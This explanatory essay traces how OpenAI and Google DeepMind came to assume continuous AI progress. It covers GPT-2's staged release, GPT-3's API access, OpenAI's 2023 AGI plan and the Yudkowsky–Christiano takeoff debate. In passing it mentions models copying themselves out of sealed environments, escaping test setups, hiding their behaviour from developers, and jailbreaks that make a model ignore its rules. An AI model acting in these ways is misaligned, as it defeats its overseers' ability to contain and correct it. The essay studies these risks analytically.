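# How OpenAI and Google DeepMind came to assume continuous AI progress, and what critics objected

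## What continuous progress means and why safety plans depend on it

In March 2025, OpenAI said in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it no longer saw the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a sudden moment, but saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. A month later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. The plan assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. Both companies are frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), and their assumptions about how AI will progress determine much of what they prepare for.

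AGI is an AI system that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive tasks, but developers set the threshold differently. In 2023 OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defined it as systems "generally smarter than humans". Another OpenAI definition, quoted by Fast Company Middle East in September 2026, is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Shah and colleagues plan for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Systems meeting these definitions could arrive years apart. If progress is continuous, the choice of definition matters little, because crossing any of these thresholds brings no sudden change.

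### Four things the word can describe

People who call AI progress "continuous" mean roughly that it holds no large surprises. They are not using the word in its mathematical sense. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff*, an entry in a personal wiki, points out that even a very abrupt rise of AI can be modeled as a continuous function. In this debate, people who use the word may be talking about any of four things.

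DeepMind describes progress in terms of how AI capability changes with inputs. These inputs are the computation, data and research effort used to make AI more capable, including research that AI systems do themselves. Progress is continuous in this sense if a modest increase in inputs produces a modest gain in capability. A jump, or discontinuity, is a gain far larger than the increase in inputs would suggest.

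Progress that is continuous with respect to inputs can still speed up sharply in calendar time. Suppose a model gains one point on some scale each time its developer doubles the inputs. If a doubling takes a year, the model gains one point a year. If AI systems take over the research and a doubling takes a month, it gains twelve points a year, but a plot of capability against doublings of inputs is the same straight line in both cases. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a significant chance that AI with expert-level skill in machine-learning research would produce a large jump with respect to time. They say their assumption would still hold, because the inputs would have accelerated too.

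Continuous progress can still be fast. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from each millimetre to the next but which you still would not want to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, by Cotra and Piper, describes an even faster scenario, in which a laboratory whose AI can fully replace its staff multiplies its workforce 100,000-fold and could reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

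The field's older terms make the two curves easy to confuse. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. "Fast" or "slow" ought to refer to the length of that period, but many writers have used "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known advocate of the slow view, defined it in economic terms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it doubles within one. That is still fast by ordinary standards. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained about the usage in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, and guessed that smooth takeoffs would on average be shorter than sharp ones, because AI would help build better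 AI throughout rather than mainly near the end. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of an AI safety textbook, separates speed from continuity more clearly, defining speed as how quickly AI becomes superintelligent and continuity as a measure of surprise.

The public sees releases rather than either of these curves, and the size of the step from one released model to the next depends on the developer's schedule as well as on the technology. If two companies had equally good models internally the whole time, one that released every improvement would take small steps, while one that trained in private for two years before releasing would take one large step. OpenAI is at least partly referring to the continuity of releases when it counts the steady growth in models' usefulness as an advantage for safety, because the world then encounters better AI gradually. But developers can choose to release in small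 steps, so small steps are weak evidence about whether capabilities could jump. They also do little to reduce the risk from a model that a company uses only internally.

The danger a system poses and the way it behaves can change abruptly even when its ability grows smoothly. Some harms require a minimum level of competence, so the harm a system can do may stay close to zero and then rise steeply. This is a threshold effect, a large change in what a system can do or cause when a smoothly growing ability passes some level. Behaviour can shift in a similar way. If a model cannot escape its test environment, its developer learns little about what it would do if it could.

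### How a smooth ability produces an abrupt result

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the whole task fail. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰. Raising its reliability per step from 90% to 99% therefore raises its chance of completing the task from about 12% to about 82%.

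Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same simple model to calculate how long a task a system can complete. For a required success rate *s*, the length is about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Setting *s* to one half gives the last column here.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | about 3 steps |
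| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 steps |

The formula is continuous, but the model's usefulness changes abruptly. When the model succeeds 12% of the time, a person has to check everything and will usually have to start again. At 82%, the person can mostly let the model work alone. Someone who followed only a test of single steps would have seen a rise of nine percentage points. If the 20 steps are the ones needed to break into a company's network, that rise is enough to turn an attacker who usually fails into one who usually succeeds.

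An improvement from 90% to 99% is not obviously small, though, since it cuts the error rate tenfold. A developer who also tests a model at 95% gets a warning before reaching 99%, so how sudden the change looks depends partly on how far apart the tested models are. An attacker who can retry freely also doesn't need an 82% success rate, because at 12% they succeed about once every eight attempts on average. The dangerous level therefore depends on the consequences of failure for the attacker as well as on the model.

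Real models do not follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary pairing words with numbers, telling them which word to look up at each turn, and asking them to keep a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when the conversation contained their earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed over 100. This is a toy task, but a forecast based on V3's score would have badly underestimated R1.

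Newer systems still do worse on longer tasks. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write code that builds working 3D scenes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on one set of 13-step tasks as on short ones. The same model held up much better inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model can also affect the point at which it becomes reliable. When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, Axios cautioned in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that it was not yet clear whether the model could do advanced work in the real world without critical errors.

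### Why safety plans depend on the answer

If the next system will be similar to the current one and only somewhat better, a developer can make it safe by trial and error, fixing the problems it finds in the current system and applying the lessons to the next. CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Today a developer that learns of a jailbreak can patch it in the next version. In a very fast takeoff, it might have to prevent every jailbreak before deployment, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely by the time a patch was ready.

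If the next AI system will not resemble the present one, people have to design its safeguards before they have seen it. Shah and colleagues think it very likely that they would have missed some major problem if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. In 2023 OpenAI said it deployed weaker systems first partly to minimise "one shot to get it right" situations.

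Trial and error needs more than one kind of smoothness, though. If capability depends predictably on inputs, a developer can roughly foresee what is coming. Shah and colleagues would use that foresight to strengthen the sealed environments in which models run before any model can copy itself out of them. But the developer also needs enough calendar time to do the work, so the DeepMind plan relies on AI systems taking over part of the safety research if progress accelerates. Small steps between releases have the separate benefit of giving the public and governments time to adjust.

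None of this guarantees that what a developer learns from making one system safe will still hold for a more capable one. OpenAI itself calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a test that works on a weak system can fail on a strong one without any jump in capability between them, I think the main point of disagreement is whether safety lessons carry over.

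Critics can accept that capability rises smoothly with inputs and still expect AI to go from harmless to uncontrollable within months, or expect safety methods to fail on stronger systems. DeepMind's definition explicitly allows for such rapid change, while OpenAI's statement does not distinguish progress relative to inputs from progress over time. The underlying question in the dispute is whether the developers answered the objections to gradual development or defined continuity so that the objections no longer applied.

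### Iterative deployment and staged release

OpenAI and one of its former staff members disagree about the company's history, and their disagreement depends on the difference between two similar-sounding release practices. Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI systems, learning from how each is used, and applying the lessons to the next one. Staged release means releasing a single system in steps, by model size or by group of users, with assessment between the steps.

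OpenAI used the term "staged release" for GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019 but at first withheld in its full size. In a May update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time" and said its purpose was to let people assess the models and discuss their implications after each stage. OpenAI had already trained all four sizes by then, so what it learned from the smaller versions could affect whether and when it published the largest, but not how it built that model. Under iterative deployment, a developer applies what it learns to a system it has not yet built.

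The practices do overlap. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the GPT-2 release, describes using findings from smaller models to inform what the company did with larger ones, which is close to the later idea.

The meaning of "staged release" has also changed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post *Staged release*, in 2019 the term meant publishing a weaker version first, but for models that users reach only through a company's servers, it now loosely means giving access to fewer people first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI recently limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses at first so that they could address vulnerabilities. A company can also withdraw access to a model on its own servers, which it cannot do once it has published the model's files, as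 OpenAI did with GPT-2.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI presented its withholding of GPT-2 as a result of the old view that progress would be discontinuous. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that the gradual release already reflected the iterative philosophy, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. GPT-2 is an early example of iterative deployment if the term only means proceeding in steps and checking before each one. But if it means putting each system into wide use to make the next one better, holding back a finished model for nine months looks more like the caution OpenAI says it has left behind.

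## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI gave its reasons for withholding GPT-2 on the day it announced the model, and it explained each later release. Six years later, the company said that a belief in sudden progress had played a part in the decision. Readers can check that claim against the explanations it gave at the time.

### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numerical values adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI also used more than ten times as much data.

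OpenAI tested GPT-2 on standard language tasks without training it on any of them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, where a model has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, it got 70.7% right. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score at least 92%. On LAMBADA, where a model has to supply the last word of a passage, it raised the record from 59.2% to 63.2%, far below the human score of at least 95%. It could also summarise, translate and answer questions about a text to some degree, though specialised systems did all of this better.

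The public mostly noticed how well GPT-2 wrote. OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and the model continued the story with a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane took this plausible name and employer for a scientist in that region as a sign that the model had learned more than syntax. The model also gave the unicorns a single horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. OpenAI acknowledged that good samples usually took a few tries, and that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

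Howard (2019), who had helped develop some of the techniques behind GPT-2, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that he saw no real algorithmic leap in the model. He still thought OpenAI had demonstrated something qualitatively new, and every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. But GPT-2 was not obviously a jump in DeepMind's sense, because its inputs had also grown a lot, with tenfold increases in both model size and data.

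### The reasons OpenAI gave

In February OpenAI released only the smallest of the four versions, along with code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. This broke with the field's custom. As Shevlane explains, AI researchers normally put their code and trained models online so that others can check the results and build on them.

OpenAI staged the release mainly because it was concerned about misuse. It listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam, and phishing. People could already write all of these by hand, so the worry was about scale. A model that wrote passable text would make disinformation campaigns cheaper to run.

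The company also described the decision as an experiment in how AI researchers should publish. It was not sure it had made the right choice, but it thought the field would eventually have to settle such questions, as biotechnology and cybersecurity had tried to do. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but it thought withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences.

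OpenAI justified the staged release by quoting its Charter, the statement of principles it had published in April 2018. OpenAI still published most of its research then, but it wrote that it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In February 2019 it suggested that GPT-2 might be an early case of those concerns, which it expected to grow.

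OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor a sudden leap in capability in these reasons or in its announcements of the later releases in May, August and November. It warned that people would use an existing model to deceive others. It expected this problem to get worse as models improved, which if anything suggests gradual progress. Its staff may still have privately believed in a sudden leap.

The connection to AGI is weaker. Much of the Charter is about AGI, and in it OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But a race could leave too little time whether or not capabilities jumped. OpenAI also said in the Charter that it expected AI to have a broad effect on society before AGI.

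Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that if the field succeeded in building AGI, it would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating some. So Clark saw GPT-2 partly as practice for AGI. But such practice is useful whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually, and he didn't say which he expected.

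### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss its release strategy again in six months. It did not use the term "staged release" or promise to publish the larger models, though it may have meant to release everything from the start. Shevlane writes that the policy initially looked like "partial release". In May OpenAI named staged release as its policy, along with "partnership-based sharing", which gave selected outside researchers private access to the larger versions. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of OpenAI's stance.

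| Date in 2019 | Size released | Share of full model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

Some accounts list the two smallest models at 117 million and 345 million parameters, figures that OpenAI later said it had miscounted.

For the May release, OpenAI judged that the medium-sized model carried more risk of misuse than the small one but substantially less than the full one. It also thought many groups could already train a model similar to the medium one. It had considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how much human work that took, and how soon others were likely to publish their own versions. To help researchers build detectors, it published text samples from all four models, including the two it was still withholding. It provided about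 250,000 samples per model for each of two settings for choosing the next word.

In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless its research partners found something alarming or people misused the 774-million version. Neither happened, and OpenAI released the full model on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). By then other developers had published larger language models, but OpenAI said it had kept to its "original staged release plan" so that the field would have one complete example to study. The word "original" is questionable, since the plan had no name until May. Because larger models were already public, the final release tells us little about whether OpenAI would have held GPT-2 back if the findings had been worse.

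### How convincing the text was

The best evidence on whether GPT-2 could deceive readers came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in the Cornell study had found GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the GPT-2 articles and picked which ones to show, as a real disinformation operation might, so the model on its own might have done worse.

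The Cornell researchers also compared model sizes, surveying about 500 people for each. OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the model's size, but the first raised the score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to release the full model.

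That is an argument from gradual progress. If the next model is barely more convincing than one already public, releasing it should add little risk. The argument assumes that credibility is what limits the harm. But a spammer who has to read every output and discard the bad ones may care more about how often the model produces usable text, and a modest improvement in that rate could make the checking unnecessary. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since it expected misuse to become more likely as outputs became "more reliable and coherent".

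Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) later published the full study of three experiments. They found that readers considered GPT-2 text as credible as the original news story when a human editor had selected the text. But the text did little to change readers' views on contested foreign policy issues. This somewhat weakens the case for alarm, because readers can accept a fake article as genuine without being persuaded by it. OpenAI also had a stake in the work. Kreps and colleagues disclosed that it had supplied early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement and that Brundage was its employee.

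### Detection and misuse

In August OpenAI estimated that a detector of synthetic text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. OpenAI's own detector, released in November, caught about 95% of the full model's text.

An accuracy of 95% is too low when most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 1% are synthetic, and its detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It catches 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 genuine ones, so about five out of six flagged posts come from real people. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector flags only 990 genuine posts, and about nine in ten flagged posts are synthetic.

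People were not much better at detecting machine text. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which crowdworkers did no better than chance. In another, a tool that highlights statistically suspicious words raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that platforms would have to rely partly on metadata, such as how long someone took to write a post or how many accounts share an internet address. One finding did support releasing larger models. OpenAI reported that their text was harder to detect, but that detectors trained on it became more accurate and robust.

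OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's terrorism centre showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, after which it could generate propaganda for each. OpenAI did not report that any extremist group had done this. Meanwhile, programmers had turned GPT-2 into a tool for completing code, and others had used it for dialogue systems and grammar help.

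The absence of known misuse has at least three possible explanations. GPT-2 may never have been dangerous, the delay may have helped prevent misuse, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. The company conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. The 2019 evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it can't settle whether the caution was excessive.

In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues expected the GPT-2 release to inform "some" decisions about other large models, including the use of staged release, but they also expected new problems. They thought misusing language models would take less skill and fewer resources over time.

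### Other groups reproduce the model

Withholding a model only works until someone else publishes an equivalent. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Some developers followed OpenAI's example. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first held back the largest version of Grover, a similar model they had built to generate and detect fake news. But cooperation was inconsistent, and Solaiman and colleagues write that they were largely unable to find out how far other groups' replication efforts had progressed.

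Training GPT-2 cost little enough to make replication likely. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated that it would take about $50,000 of cloud computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. In August, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that they had trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version at Brown University for an estimated $50,000. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling did it, largely by adapting Grover's code. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most datasets they tried. They published it, arguing that many others could also replicate GPT-2 and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

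*Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* reports that a separately trained model, the same size as GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and nearly identical in its technical details, performed significantly worse. OpenAI therefore probably slowed some people down by keeping its training code and data private.

Even so, anyone willing to use the Brown version had a full-size model about six months after the February announcement, before OpenAI finished its nine-month release. Some later developers held back full access for less time. When Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered access through its own servers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

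### What critics and defenders said in 2019

Academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively. Howard summarised two complaints, that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. The complaints are compatible, since a company that withholds an ordinary model gives up little and gains publicity. He thought the first complaint missed the point, because the public cares about what a technology can do to society, not whether its method is new.

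The most developed case for release was *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient by Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the magazine. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout, but a person who knows that photographs can be faked is harder to fool. He therefore argued that the best defence against a deceptive technology is to make its power widely known, and pointed out that thirty years of Photoshop had done society relatively little harm.

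Zhang also argued that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse, and that secrecy would damage a field that had advanced quickly because researchers shared their work. He had at first judged the model partly on the wrong samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang acknowledged in a correction that the unselected outputs were much closer in quality to the showcase stories than he had thought. Despite the letter's title, he accepted that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one.

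*OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, The Gradient, rejected the Photoshop comparison, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The disagreement is partly about volume, since scepticism may protect a reader from one false article but does less to help someone find honest comments among thousands of automated ones.

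Another defence drew on computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw is expected to help people prepare before publishing the details. OpenAI had called the release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Howard, who developed the comparison, thought a delay of a couple of months would give people time to prepare, and he was reluctant to endorse a norm under which AI developers release dangerous capabilities without warning. The analogy is imperfect because a software company can usually patch a flaw, but there is no equivalent fix for people's willingness to believe well-written lies.

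However, Howard did not side with OpenAI. He argued that a foreign government could easily spend $100,000 on a disinformation campaign, so withholding the model would mainly hinder people with less money, including those trying to build defences. Solaiman and colleagues largely conceded the point about attackers, writing that staged release would primarily affect attackers at the low and middle ends of the range. The policy therefore did little to address the risk of a state interfering in an election.

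Researchers also objected to being denied access. Shevlane found that OpenAI chose to limit the spread of GPT-2 when this conflicted with wider access for research, although many researchers thought they were well placed to study the risks. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

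By August some observers were judging staged release as a precedent, separately from GPT-2 itself. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed group that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but doubted that it had warranted so much fanfare. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought the staged release had achieved little for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but might give future projects an alternative to publishing everything at once.

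## OpenAI's case for gradual progress and the critics' case against it, 2020 to 2024

In June 2020, soon after it finished publishing GPT-2, OpenAI changed how it released language models. It offered the next model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API), which let customers' software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive the model's output without getting a copy of the model. Over the next three years, the company developed an argument for gradual progress around this kind of release. By early 2023 it had said much of what it would present in 2025 as a change of mind.

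### Controlled access to GPT-3

At the launch, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. It needed money for research, most small organisations could not have run models that large, and selling access let it respond to misuse, which it could not do with GPT-2 once the files were public. It started with a private beta, planned to broaden access over time, and said it would cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns.

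OpenAI also reviewed each customer's application before it went live. Reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, and how much freedom it gave them. OpenAI worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It could make these products safer by limiting the length or subject of the output, or by requiring a person to check it.

OpenAI also expected to learn how to deploy future systems from customers' problems, which is the core of iterative deployment. Selling access gave it a commercial reason to release models too, and it was open about wanting the revenue. Its announcement doesn't show how much each motive counted.

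### What OpenAI learned from misuse

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the first two years of this policy and says that deployment taught the company far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. Its first-named author, Miles Brundage, later criticised the company's account of GPT-2.

Their best example concerns disinformation. People running earlier influence campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI expected others to use GPT-3 for the same purpose and capped the length of its output. This theory was reasonable but probably wrong. OpenAI then ran a pilot study of longer text and found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke its rules. The company came to think short posts, which make misleading content look popular, might be the greater danger.

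OpenAI also reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common. Some were advertising dubious medical products, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI built software to detect content that broke its rules and used it to filter the training data for later models, so a lesson from GPT-3 did improve the models that followed. It had filtered GPT-3's own data less aggressively because staff had thought of the model as an internal research project.

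This is a company's report on its own policy and contains no incident statistics, but it is decent evidence that developers learn from deployment when the problem is people misusing a weak model and the company can correct its mistakes. It has little bearing on a model that hides its behaviour from the company. In 2025 OpenAI used nearly the same words, about enriching its "understanding of safety and misuse", to justify iterative deployment in preparation for AGI, where the stakes are much higher.

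OpenAI knew that its approach depended on continuity. In 2022 it published a plan for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI expected the transition to more capable AI to be "somewhat continuous", but warned that most lessons from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, might not be directly useful after a major discontinuity.

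### "Planning for AGI and Beyond"

*Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 February 2023, was the company's fullest statement of the case. It said that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". OpenAI therefore planned to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each. The company argued that this would give governments time to regulate, economies time to adapt, and people time to work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI thought that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it put more trust in repeatedly deploying systems and quickly correcting mistakes than in planning far ahead.

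OpenAI's case for gradual progress mostly described what the company preferred rather than what it predicted. OpenAI did write that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". But it also thought an AGI that could speed up its own development might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and it expected the final stages of the transition to go fast even if the early ones were slow. Releasing models in small steps would help little in those final stages. OpenAI hoped developers would agree to slow down at critical junctures in them.

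Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been wrong to think it should release everything, and that it now wanted to share access to its systems safely. He still expected wider use of AI to do good on the whole, and OpenAI continued to publish some models openly.

In the post, OpenAI also promised to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the risks of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. Its examples of such risks were helping malicious actors, disrupting society and the economy, and accelerating an unsafe race. The post did not specify how large any of these risks would have to be, or who would decide. OpenAI supported independent audits before new releases, and said the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computation used for new models.

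Some readers thought it was too early to plan for AGI. In *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, Bashir (2023) argued that the kind of model behind ChatGPT had fundamental limitations that stood in the way of AGI. This objection is separate from the question of whether progress would be sudden or gradual, since AGI could be far off and still arrive abruptly.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

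Altman had asked several people to review a draft, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Soares later published his comments beside the draft and final wording, leaving out some passages of the draft at Altman's request. The following changes matter most for the argument about gradual progress.

| Subject | Draft | Published text |
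|---|---|---|
| Situations with only one chance | deploying weaker systems to "avoid" them | deploying weaker systems to "minimize" them |
| Who has to get AGI right | "we" | "society and the developers of AGI" |
| What OpenAI would change if risks grew | "our plans" | "our plans around continuous deployment" |
| Benefits of a gradual transition | included learning as much as possible from deployments | no longer listed this benefit |
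| Safety and capability research | OpenAI must often advance both together | added that safety progress must grow relative to capability progress |

The change from "avoid" to "minimize" is a real concession. Soares had commented that continuously deploying weak systems would not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and Altman's final wording at least allows that some would remain. Soares had also complained that the promise to change plans was too vague. The added words specify which plans would change, but they leave the trigger as vague as before and arguably weaken the promise, because a developer can stop deploying a model while still training a stronger one.

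Altman also deleted a sentence that referred to the 2022 alignment plan. Soares had objected that the approach basically wouldn't work unless the early AI systems were already very well aligned.

It isn't clear how much of this was due to Soares. The post thanks ten reviewers by name, including Paul Christiano, the leading advocate of slow takeoff. Soares thought Altman had rephrased some passages to allow for more views, sometimes including Soares's, without engaging much with the arguments.

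Soares agreed with the sentence about AGI being a point on a continuum. He also agreed that progress could become surprisingly fast once AI accelerated it, but he did not think continuous deployment would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. The continuum sentence commits OpenAI to very little, since one of the company's firmest critics could endorse it. It places levels of intelligence above the first AGI, but doesn't specify how quickly AI will move through them or whether anyone will be able to control it.

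The critics' case consists of three objections, which rest on different assumptions. A reader can reject one and accept the others.

### Objection 1: capabilities may jump

If AI capability leaps well past anything a developer has tested, experience with earlier systems will be of limited use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that AI would make such a leap in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected an AI to eventually improve its own design and become far more capable within weeks or hours, putting one project far ahead of all others.

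Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. In a simple version of the argument, each improvement an AI makes to itself enables on average *k* further improvements of the same size. If *k* is below 1, the process dies out after a total of 1/(1 − *k*) improvements, counting the first, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. If *k* is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the total has no limit. If a research team raised *k* from 0.9 to 1.1, that modest change would therefore remove the limit on the total.

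The comparison has two weaknesses. The physicists who built the first reactor had calculated roughly when it would become self-sustaining, so a threshold need not surprise someone who can measure the relevant quantities. And *k* may not stay constant, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky took up this second problem in a 2013 paper on how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He argued from human evolution that a small change in a mind's design may make a huge difference to what it can do. Human and chimpanzee brains are biologically similar, yet humans built a technological civilisation, and did so very quickly on an evolutionary timescale.

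Hanson expected gradual change, but according to Astral Codex Ten he also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which looked less plausible as machine learning advanced. Christiano took over as the main gradualist, and his *Takeoff speeds* (2018) still gives the strongest reply to the first objection. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the economy, and a military that used it would be almost as strong as one with the full version. The more powerful system would therefore enter a world that had already changed.

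Christiano also answered the chimpanzee argument. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science or accumulate technology, so these abilities could improve quickly once selection began to favour them. AI companies work directly on abilities that people will pay for, so he thought they were less likely to leave an easy and enormous improvement undiscovered until the last moment.

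Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this at length in 2021. In a transcript from 14 September (MIRI, 2021), Yudkowsky responded live to *Takeoff speeds* before the two talked. He called it disingenuous for Christiano to say that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. The effects come sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, he argued, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect the large effects to be further in the future.

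Much of the later discussion was about games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had beaten the best human players years before most experts expected it. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump. He asked Yudkowsky to picture a graph of chess programs' strength over time and say whether neural networks made a noticeable bump. He argued that Go programs had improved so fast because few people had been investing in them before. In November Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a system that had reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought the report, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had volunteered a small piece of evidence for Christiano's side. The two did not end up agreeing.

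Games are a weak test of the disagreement, because Christiano's argument is mainly about technologies that many well-funded groups are competing to improve, and there was little money in building systems that could learn Atari games with less practice. Language models are a better test, and the evidence from them is mixed. Developers train them at a few widely spaced sizes, and with GPT-3 the ability to do arithmetic went from almost nothing to halfway up its curve from one size to the next. Christiano could be right about the overall trend even if a new model badly surprised its own developer.

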